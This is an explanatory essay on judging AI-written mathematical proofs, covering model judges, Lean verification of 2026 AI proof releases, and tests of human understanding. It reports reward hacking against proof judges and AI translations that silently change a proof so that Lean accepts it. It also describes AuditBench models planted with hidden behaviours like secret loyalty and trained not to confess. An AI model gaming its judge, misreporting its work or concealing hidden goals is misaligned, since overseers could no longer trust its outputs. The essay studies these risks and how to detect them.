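Developers can use a judge to choose among many attempts at a proof or to reward a model during training. Choosing among attempts has worked fairly well. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored them all. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 out of 7, close to the 4.62 that always picking the best proof would have given. A version of o3 that gave only pass/fail verdicts chose proofs averaging 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it passed.

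ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, which developers usually lack for new mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini judge its own proofs without either. Selecting proofs by its scores or pass/fail verdicts raised the share that were correct from 26% to about 36%. Selecting them by comparing pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. Comparing two attempts may partly make up for the lack of a marking scheme.

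Choosing among several proofs by the judge's verdict can also select for the judge's mistakes. If a model makes five flawed attempts at a theorem, and the judge has an independent 38% chance of passing each one, there is a 91% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who reports only the attempt that passed would be presenting a convincing but flawed proof with the judge's approval.

Training puts more pressure on a judge than selection does, because the model can learn to produce the features that earn high scores. Ma and colleagues have not yet trained a model with ProofGrader, so its effect on proof-writing is unknown. The errors they found suggest that a model might learn, for example, to copy the structure of a marking scheme or add an impressive framework. Formatting could matter too, since Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher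 scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though this accounted for less than 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this pattern.

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training for approval made wrong answers more convincing. A developer who trains on a judge's scores could check for this problem by having experts regularly grade a random sample of the proofs the judge passes. If the judge's scores rise during training but the experts' scores do not, the model is learning to get higher scores rather than to prove theorems.

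## What does a computer-checked proof settle when no one can read it?

Fluent writing can sway a model judge or a tired referee, but it doesn't affect the result from a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. That result applies only to the exact statement in the code. This limit became important in autumn 2026, when AI companies and their employees released proofs that were too long or too obscure for most people to follow, and a computer check was often the main evidence that the proofs were correct.

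### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that anyone can reuse. In a talk on Lean, de Moura (2025) starts with a definition of an odd number, a theorem, a proof and an incorrect proof. A small example has the same parts:

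```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem five_is_odd : IsOdd 5 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as odd if there is a *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. The second line names a theorem, states it after the colon and gives the proof after the `:=` sign. The proof is the number 2 and the word `rfl`, which makes Lean check by calculation that 5 equals 2 × 2 + 1. If the proof used 3 instead of 2, Lean would compare 5 with 7 and reject it.

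This method relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming. As The Indian Express explains, it relates propositions to types and proofs to programs. A type is a category of object that a program can handle, such as "whole number". Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. It checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type.

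People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use commands that build the terms, and an AI model can write those commands too. Neither the commands nor the model has to be reliable, because a small part of Lean called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished term. A reviewer can therefore ignore how the proof was produced and ask what the kernel has accepted.

### What acceptance leaves open

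The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind, so a person has to judge that. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake here causes no visible failure. The kernel accepts a valid proof of a different theorem.

Subtraction shows how this can happen. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. Lean subtracts *m* + 1 by subtracting *m* and then stepping down by one, and a step down from 0 stays at 0. Writing "pred" for the step down,

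$$n-(n+1)=\text{pred}(n-n)=\text{pred}(0)=0$$

Lean can prove "*n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every *n*" for natural numbers, although the answer for integers is −1. The proof is correct, and the statement misleads only readers who give the minus sign its usual meaning.

The same convention can make a serious claim trivial. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that *a*(*n*) is never smaller than *b*(*n*), and writes this as *a*(*n*) − *b*(*n*) ≥ 0. If both are natural numbers, Lean can prove the inequality immediately for any *a* and *b*, because no natural number is below zero. It holds even when *a*(*n*) is *n* and *b*(*n*) is *n*², because at *n* = 5, for example, Lean evaluates 5 − 25 as 0. Writing *b*(*n*) ≤ *a*(*n*) avoids the problem.

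A definition can also hide a gap between what was proved and what was claimed. On the Lean community's message board, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the real function. Two months later, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of Lean in *New Member* as a proof for the Yang–Mills problem in physics. The proof started from four constants in Washburn's own framework, so a reader would have to examine that framework before accepting that the theorem was about the Yang–Mills problem.

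Both posters stressed that their code contained no `sorry`, a word that makes Lean accept a step without proof and issue a warning. A complete proof can't contain `sorry`, but leaving it out doesn't guarantee that the theorem has been proved. Lean proofs normally rest on three standard axioms, and an author can add another that assumes the theorem itself. Lean files can also contain programs that run during checking, and a malicious one could interfere with the result.

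The Erdős problems website, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, has published advice on how to increase confidence in AI-generated proofs. In February 2026, Tao recommended it to people about to judge the first solutions to First Proof. He highlighted Lean, writing that a Lean formalisation, used correctly, can provide extremely high confidence that a proof establishes the desired claim. If an AI wrote the code without supervision from a Lean expert, the formalisation may be worthless, because the code may add axioms, use malicious programs or contain a subtle error in the statement that lets the claim be "proven on a technicality". Tao considered such an error a particular risk when an AI has also written the formal statement.

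A reviewer can follow much of this advice mechanically. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean code, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to noze, the ten main files contained no `sorry`, no added axioms and no use of `native_decide`, a shortcut that trusts compiled code instead of the kernel. A simple text search of the whole release would have raised a false alarm, because `sorry` appeared in test files for Comparator, a tool for rechecking proofs independently. A mathematician still has to read the ten statements and decide whether they match the named conjectures.

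The kernel itself may have bugs. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that someone could exploit one to get invalid reasoning accepted. An AI system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code might also find a bug by accident. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

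### From the Kepler conjecture to automatic formalisation

Mathematicians turned to computer checking partly because refereeing had sometimes failed. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole. According to The Indian Express, this led Hales to look for a way to check it by computer. The formalisation took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines of code.

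AI has made this kind of work much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. That is 26 times as much code as the Kepler project produced, and the company gave no indication in its account that anyone had read it all.

In both cases, people already knew the argument. Hales had written his proof before he formalised it, and Claude worked from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Human formalisers also learn a proof as they work on it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which maps every statement in the proof and how they depend on one another. Volunteers with a few spare hours could each take on one goal. The finished code came with this readable map, which an AI-written formalisation may lack.

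### Navier–Stokes: a paper and code that disagree

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release included a paper and Lean code. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, states the problem in several versions. OpenAI says it has proved versions C and D, in which solutions can break down, but doesn't intend to claim the prize. After its agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

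The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls the code the most important part of the release, because anyone can check it without taking the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) was more cautious, calling the announcement a milestone but saying only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

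*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why a Lean check can justify confidence in a theorem but not in the paper's written proof. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't test whether the code follows the original argument. If the written proof is wrong, any code that passes must contain a different proof.

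They demonstrate this with the claim that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ \ge 0 \quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

The claim is true, but the written proof is wrong. It factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative, but at *x* = 0 the first factor is −1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who knew only that the code had passed might conclude that the written proof was correct.

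In the Navier–Stokes release, one mismatch concerns a bound on how much an operation can enlarge a function. The function *F* is smooth, repeats in two directions and averages zero. The operator *N* differentiates *F* in a fixed direction, and *N*⁻¹ reverses this. The size of a function "to order *m*" is the largest value that the function or any of its first *m* orders of derivatives reaches. The paper and the code bound the result as follows:

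$$\text{Paper:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{m}\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{m}\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}$$

The paper's version is stronger because it requires bounds on only four extra derivatives. Its argument splits *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. Bounded derivatives up to order *m* + 4 limit the size of each wave to about (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Reversing *N* can multiply this by about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives by about |*k*|^*m*. This leaves about (1 + |*k*|)^−3, and the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead uses a series with exponent −4, so it requires one more derivative.

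This short argument for the stronger bound looks sound, so the mismatch is not evidence of an error in the paper. But the computer check covers only the weaker bound, so it does not support the stronger one. The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues work through is larger. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper and the code bound the same integral differently. The code's bound includes an extra quantity, and the paper's bound cannot be derived from the code's.

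The researchers checked both passages by hand and also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. They began their prompts by saying they were concerned that the translation was unfaithful. This could encourage a model to find fault, but anyone can confirm these two mismatches by comparing the texts. The researchers also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a person from comparing one paper with one body of code, though the researchers found that work delicate and very time-consuming.

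They make no claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they recommend that it go through the same peer review as any other.

### Hundreds of manuscripts, partly formalised

Most of the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October have no formal check. There were 722, covering 372 families of results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used, which left 719 in its repository. The Indian Express reports that, by OpenAI's own count, 300 of their main results (about 42%) have Lean formalisations. For the other 419, readers have only the prose and whatever checking OpenAI did before release.

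24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which summarises an article by Melissa Lee in The Conversation, says that besides the withdrawn papers, OpenAI corrected several others whose faults had invalidated the claimed results. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read a paper on a problem he had long found interesting, but it was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, which the model labelled a serious hallucination. That label is weak evidence against the result, given how model judges perform on harder mathematics.

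A faithful formalisation would have exposed the sign error, because the kernel rejects a step that doesn't follow. But an AI system might have corrected the sign while writing the code, as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorisation, and left the error in the manuscript. So a formal check is a better guide to which of the 719 theorems are true than to which of the papers are correct.

Lean doesn't check who deserves credit, either. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper on OpenAI's August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had initially said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

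### Yang–Mills: which theorem did the code prove?

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a proof of existence would show that it is mathematically well founded. The Clay Institute's problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI does not claim to have proved this part.

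OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof but gave it to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee said that, before releasing it, they "would like to be convinced that it is correct", Hindustan Times reports. A group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on its releases called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University. According to OpenAI's timetable, quoted in the post, its models found the written proof on 9 September and the company finished the formalisation on 16 October.

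On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the formal code matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that they have since released the manuscript too.

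Woit disputes what the theorem means, not whether Lean accepts the code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the code proves only "weak existence", which the official problem text by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten excludes. One way to construct a quantum field theory is to approximate it on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but by itself it may not show that the limit is unique or has the properties the theory needs. The official text accepts such an argument only if other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap.

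Jaffe was on the committee that approved the proof, and Mint quotes Witten as calling it a "very important milestone". Their judgment carries weight because they wrote the problem text, but a proof can be important without meeting the text's conditions. Woit's objection is specific, and other experts can test it by comparing the formal theorem with the text. His wider dismissal of the manuscript as "slop" is less well supported, since he says he took only a quick look at part of it.

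The committee has confirmed less of OpenAI's broader announcement, which also claimed proofs that quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics" exist. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the committee's assessments of these parts as highly incomplete. It adds that the model in the second claim has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

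### The Riemann hypothesis: code without a paper

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released on 20 November with a four-page statement and no conventional proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the Lean code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a chain of transformations to replace the technique and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

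Nobody could referee this proof in the ordinary way, but reviewers could test each way a Lean certificate can fail. Checking that the formal statement expressed the intended claim was easier than in the Yang–Mills case because the statement already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that added it to Mathlib, so it was not written to suit this proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the proof could be used to derive statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which might well have exposed an error in the formal statement.

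Sutherland found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. To guard against malicious code, reviewers ran their checkers on a separate, inert export of the proof. The table shows how far four of these checkers had got by 22 November.

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules; a recheck of the full export was still running |
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
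| con-leche | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the recheck was unfinished and that none of the completed checks had found an error. Mint reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs must also rest on assumptions, but they make an undetected bug much less likely.

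The Lean and Mathlib communities' "full confidence" is therefore well supported, and it comes from people outside Anthropic. But it does not extend to Alpöge's claim that the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis in full. The checked theorems include the version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, but not versions for wider families of L-functions.

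Alpöge admits he can explain little of the proof. He warned that his account of Claude's part, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this figure a joke. He also said that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft guide to the methods, but there is still no conventional proof.

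On 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a formal check alone is not enough to win the prize.

### Is a checked proof enough?

The case for accepting a checked proof is strongest when people want to know only whether a theorem is true. Many results in number theory, and some in computing, assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If a result needs only the version for Dirichlet L-functions, mathematicians can now drop the assumption without understanding why it holds. Experts already rely on formal checks in this way. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an OpenAI proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016 was correct because there was supposedly a Lean formalisation, though he said he would need time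 to digest the proof. Even Woit, a harsh critic of OpenAI's physics, grants in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a Lean-verified proof of an important new mathematical result contains something worthwhile.

The Association for Human Mathematics argued that no mathematician could confirm the Riemann proof with full certainty. The same is true of many long proofs that people have refereed. To cast specific doubt on the result, a critic would need to find a fault in the formal statement, the axioms or the checkers. The length of the code is not such a fault, because the kernel checks every line.

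A stronger objection is that truth is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide mathematical exploration but are not its destination. According to the Indian Express, he argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and that reaching a solution too quickly may cut off that exploration. He called further optimisation of problem-solving alone "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". Sundararajan asked whether a theorem that nobody can understand counts as proven. She also objected to companies that release unverified proofs in bulk and leave other researchers to check them without pay.

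These objections aren't reasons to doubt a checked theorem, but a formal check doesn't answer them. Kevin Buzzard, a leading Lean expert at Imperial College London, holds both views. According to Hindustan Times, he told a meeting at the Royal Society that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

Whether the rest can follow later depends on how well people can extract ideas from the code. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. Yuen could already see that the proof of his open problem starts where his own paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. But that proof came with a written argument, and Yuen is an expert who had worked on the problem for years.

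An AI-written guide to the Riemann code would be harder to trust. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, translating a formal proof back into ordinary language raises the same problem as translating a written proof into Lean, because someone must check that the two arguments match, and the kernel can't do this. A guide could be clear, convincing and about a true theorem, yet describe an argument that the code doesn't contain.

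## How can a reviewer's understanding be tested independently?

A reviewer who claims to understand a proof or an explanation may only be describing a feeling of understanding. A better check is to give the reviewer a task that is meant to require understanding and has a known answer. People can often find the answer without understanding the material, so the tester has to anticipate shortcuts.

### Predicting a model's output

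The most common test of an explanation is forward simulation. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared it with two related tasks. They invented a system that recommends food or medicine to aliens by following a short list of rules. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. The aliens were fictional, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

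Participants could see the rules and three facts about an alien. They had to do one of the following:

- simulation: work out a recommendation that follows the rules;
- verification: say whether a given recommendation follows the rules;
- counterfactual: say whether the answer to the verification question would change if one of the facts changed.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowd workers and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer on average to answer counterfactual ("what if") questions than simulation questions. They were also less accurate on counterfactual questions in all six experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The researchers suggest that people answer a counterfactual question by simulating first, which would explain the extra time. A good score on simulation questions may therefore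 overstate how well someone can answer counterfactual questions about the same explanation.

The rules in this experiment were the whole system, so a wrong answer could only be the participant's mistake. With a real model, the explanation may be unfaithful, in which case a reader who applies it perfectly will still make wrong predictions. A low score then doesn't show whether the reader or the explanation was at fault.

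People can also predict a model's answers well without using the explanation. If the model usually answers yes, they can always predict yes. If it is usually right, they can answer the question themselves and assume the model agrees. Using equal numbers of yes and no answers prevents the first shortcut, and a comparison group without the explanation shows how much the second one helps. Even with both precautions, people who predict accurately may misunderstand the mechanism and name the wrong rule.

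### Predicting the effect of a changed input

A harder test is to show reviewers a model's explanation of one answer and ask them to predict its answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation supports such predictions. A good explanation should be general, so that reviewers can predict the model's answers to other questions, and precise, so that those predictions are right. Suppose a model says that bats can fly because they have wings. A reviewer would infer that it would also say ostriches can fly. If the model says they can't, the explanation is imprecise, even though bats do have wings.

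To isolate the effect of the explanation, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the same predictor guess twice:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)}=P(x,\,y,\,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}=P(x,\,y,\,e,\,x_{\text{cf}})$$

Here *P* is the predictor, *x* is the original input, *y* is the model's answer to *x*, *x*<sub>cf</sub> is the changed input and *e* is the explanation. If the second guesses are right more often than the first, the explanation helped.

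Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people. GPT-4 had answered 50 yes-or-no questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained its answers. Participants predicted how it would answer seven altered versions of each question. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 out of 5 without the explanation to 4.38 with it, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

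Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behavior. A gain of two percentage points is weak support for this, since it could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. People's confidence rose much more than any improvement in prediction could justify.

Many participants seem to have predicted that the model would repeat its original answer. This works when the change to the question is minor. When the new question only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. When it overturned an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing. A tester can make this shortcut no better than guessing by choosing changes that reverse the model's answer half the time.

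Replacing the participants with model judges would have made the explanations look much more helpful. Explanations raised a strong model judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31. But the model judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its gains are weak evidence of whether people understand an explanation.

### Predicting the effect of a change inside the model

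Two mechanisms can produce the same output for every question a tester tries. To distinguish them, the tester can change a value inside the model and ask the reviewer to predict the result. For example, Huang and colleagues gave a GPT-2 XL neuron the value it has for the year 2000. A reviewer who believed the neuron's label should have been able to predict that the model would then name 2001 as the next year.

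The reviewer's prediction has to be specific, because damaging almost any important part of a model makes its output worse. A reviewer can therefore predict "worse" without knowing what the part does. The test should also include parts that play no role in the task, for which the right prediction is "no change".

With an ordinary model, a failed prediction is hard to interpret because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) provides networks whose mechanisms are known. It starts with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It then trains a second network to match the first one internally as well as in its outputs. Swapping a value in one part of the second network should change its output in the same way as the corresponding swap in the first.

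The collection has 85 networks based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2. These networks are trained, so their weights are more like an ordinary model's than Tracr's are, but the networks are still tiny. The Mary-and-John network has 24 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), compared with 144 in the smallest GPT-2.

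A reviewer might also recognise the task and recall its published mechanism, as Claude did with the Mary-and-John circuit. Testing reviewers on unpublished programs would prevent this.

### Finding a planted behaviour

A tester can also plant a behaviour, rather than a mechanism, and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents that described it. They borrowed several techniques from an earlier auditing study by Marks and colleagues (2025).

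The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a model judge rated any of them as matching the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target model to continue.

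Tools for examining a model's internals helped less. Averaged over five such tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. Checking only the quality of the evidence would not have revealed these failures.

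Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier to pass by luck. An investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool. The agent didn't have the list, but someone familiar with common worries about AI could probably guess several entries. If only one guess were allowed, picking at random from the list would succeed 7% of the time. Including some models with no planted behaviour would also reveal investigators who always report finding one.

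Finding a behaviour doesn't require knowing how the model produces it, since the agent could identify flattery just by talking to the model. The agent's success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. Behaviours that arise naturally might be harder to find than planted ones.

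### Do test results carry over to real decisions?

People usually need to decide whether to rely on a model's output, and testing whether they can predict that output is a proxy for that decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two. They showed crowd workers 24 photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

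In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred after making real decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of real decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
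| Accuracy of real decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. In real decisions, though, people caught the AI's errors much more often when the explanation showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients. Yet these people preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, and they reported understanding both kinds of explanation equally well.

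Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point difference is imprecise. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

They suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A smaller study is consistent with this. When 11 people made real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations just as closely.

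A prediction test measures what readers can do with an explanation when they have to use it, but it may not show what they will do in ordinary work. Someone whose job is to accept or reject AI outputs should also take a test in which they accept or reject outputs, some of which are wrong.

### Questions about a proof

A reader can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. *Beyond World Models* (2025) gives the example of Don Zagier's 1990 proof that certain primes are sums of two squares. The proof pairs up the elements of a finite set in two ways. The first leaves exactly one element unpaired, so the set has an odd number of elements, and the second must also leave one unpaired. That element gives the two squares. Mathematicians can easily verify this, but many struggle to see why anyone would choose that set or those pairings.

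Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, developed a way to test for more than verification. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post, lists its seven types of question. They can be illustrated with a theorem from Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026), in *Explorable Proofs*: for every integer *n*, the number *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 is a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer terms to get *p* = *n*² + 3*n* and the inner terms to get *p* + 2. The whole expression is then

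$$p(p+2)+1=(p+1)^2$$

| Type of question | Example for this proof |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Is 0 a perfect square? |
| Logical status | Is "*p* = *n*² + 3*n*" a definition or a claim that needs proof? |
| Justification | Why is the product of the inner terms *p* + 2? |
| Summary | What is the main idea, in one sentence? |
| Structure | Which part of the proof does not depend on adding 1? |
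| Transfer | What must you add to *n*(*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) to get a square every time? |
| Examples | What happens at each step when *n* = 2? |

The first three questions are about individual statements, and the others are about the proof as a whole. The transfer question is the most demanding. Its answer is 16, because the product of the outer terms and the product of the inner terms now differ by 8. Each is 4 away from their midpoint, so multiplying them gives 4² less than the square of the midpoint. Someone who remembers only "pair the terms and add 1" will get it wrong.

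Readers can find some answers without understanding the proof. For example, trying *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 quickly suggests 16. In one question, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues ask about the choice of a number in a proof, but they warn that students may answer it by matching symbols. They recommend asking why the choice is appropriate, or offering a bad choice and asking why the proof would fail.

Even without such tricks, the questions aren't trivial. Third-year students in Edinburgh averaged about 75% on a multiple-choice test built from the same framework.

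### Rebuilding the argument and using it elsewhere

Readers can also try to reconstruct the proof without looking at the text. This exposes steps that looked obvious on the page but that they can't supply themselves. Readers who have memorised the proof can pass this test without understanding it, so the tester might change the notation or ask for a proof of a slightly different statement.

Kambhamettu and colleagues tried several tests of this kind on 16 computer science students. Each student studied one pair of proofs with a chatbot and another pair in an interactive version that let them try numbers and see which earlier steps each step relied on. With the proofs hidden, the students described an argument in their own words, answered four more questions about each pair, and put scrambled steps back in order.

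The students' answers to the four questions averaged 2.59 out of 3 after the interactive version and 1.67 after the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used preferred the descriptions written after the interactive version in 77.5% of comparisons for one set of proofs and 90% for the other. The ordering puzzle showed no such difference, with students placing 93% of pairs of steps in the right order after the interactive version and 95% after the chatbot. They may have been able to work out the order from the flow of the text, so this puzzle would be a poor way to detect shallow understanding.

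The large differences on the other tests call for some caution. Several questions were about examples and links between steps, which the interactive version was designed to show. The instructor also favoured precise notation, which a student can reproduce without understanding the idea more deeply. Two graders who independently rated the descriptions for one set of proofs agreed well on the level of detail (kappa 0.82) but less well on mathematical understanding (0.56).

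Practice in explaining a proof to oneself can improve comprehension as well as reveal gaps. In *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) found that students trained to do this scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would beat about 83% of untrained ones. A 15-minute version given in a lecture also helped, and the benefit lasted.

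In research mathematics, the hardest test of understanding is to use the method on a new problem. A reader who can say which other theorems the argument would prove, and where it would fail, has learned more than that one result is true. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a related test, from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, of whether a method can be shown to be natural once it has been seen. According to the essay, nobody has yet applied this test to the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Successfully imitating the proof would not be enough to pass, because a reader can sometimes adapt a proof by changing symbols until a proof assistant accepts the result.

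### Planted errors and the value of an approval

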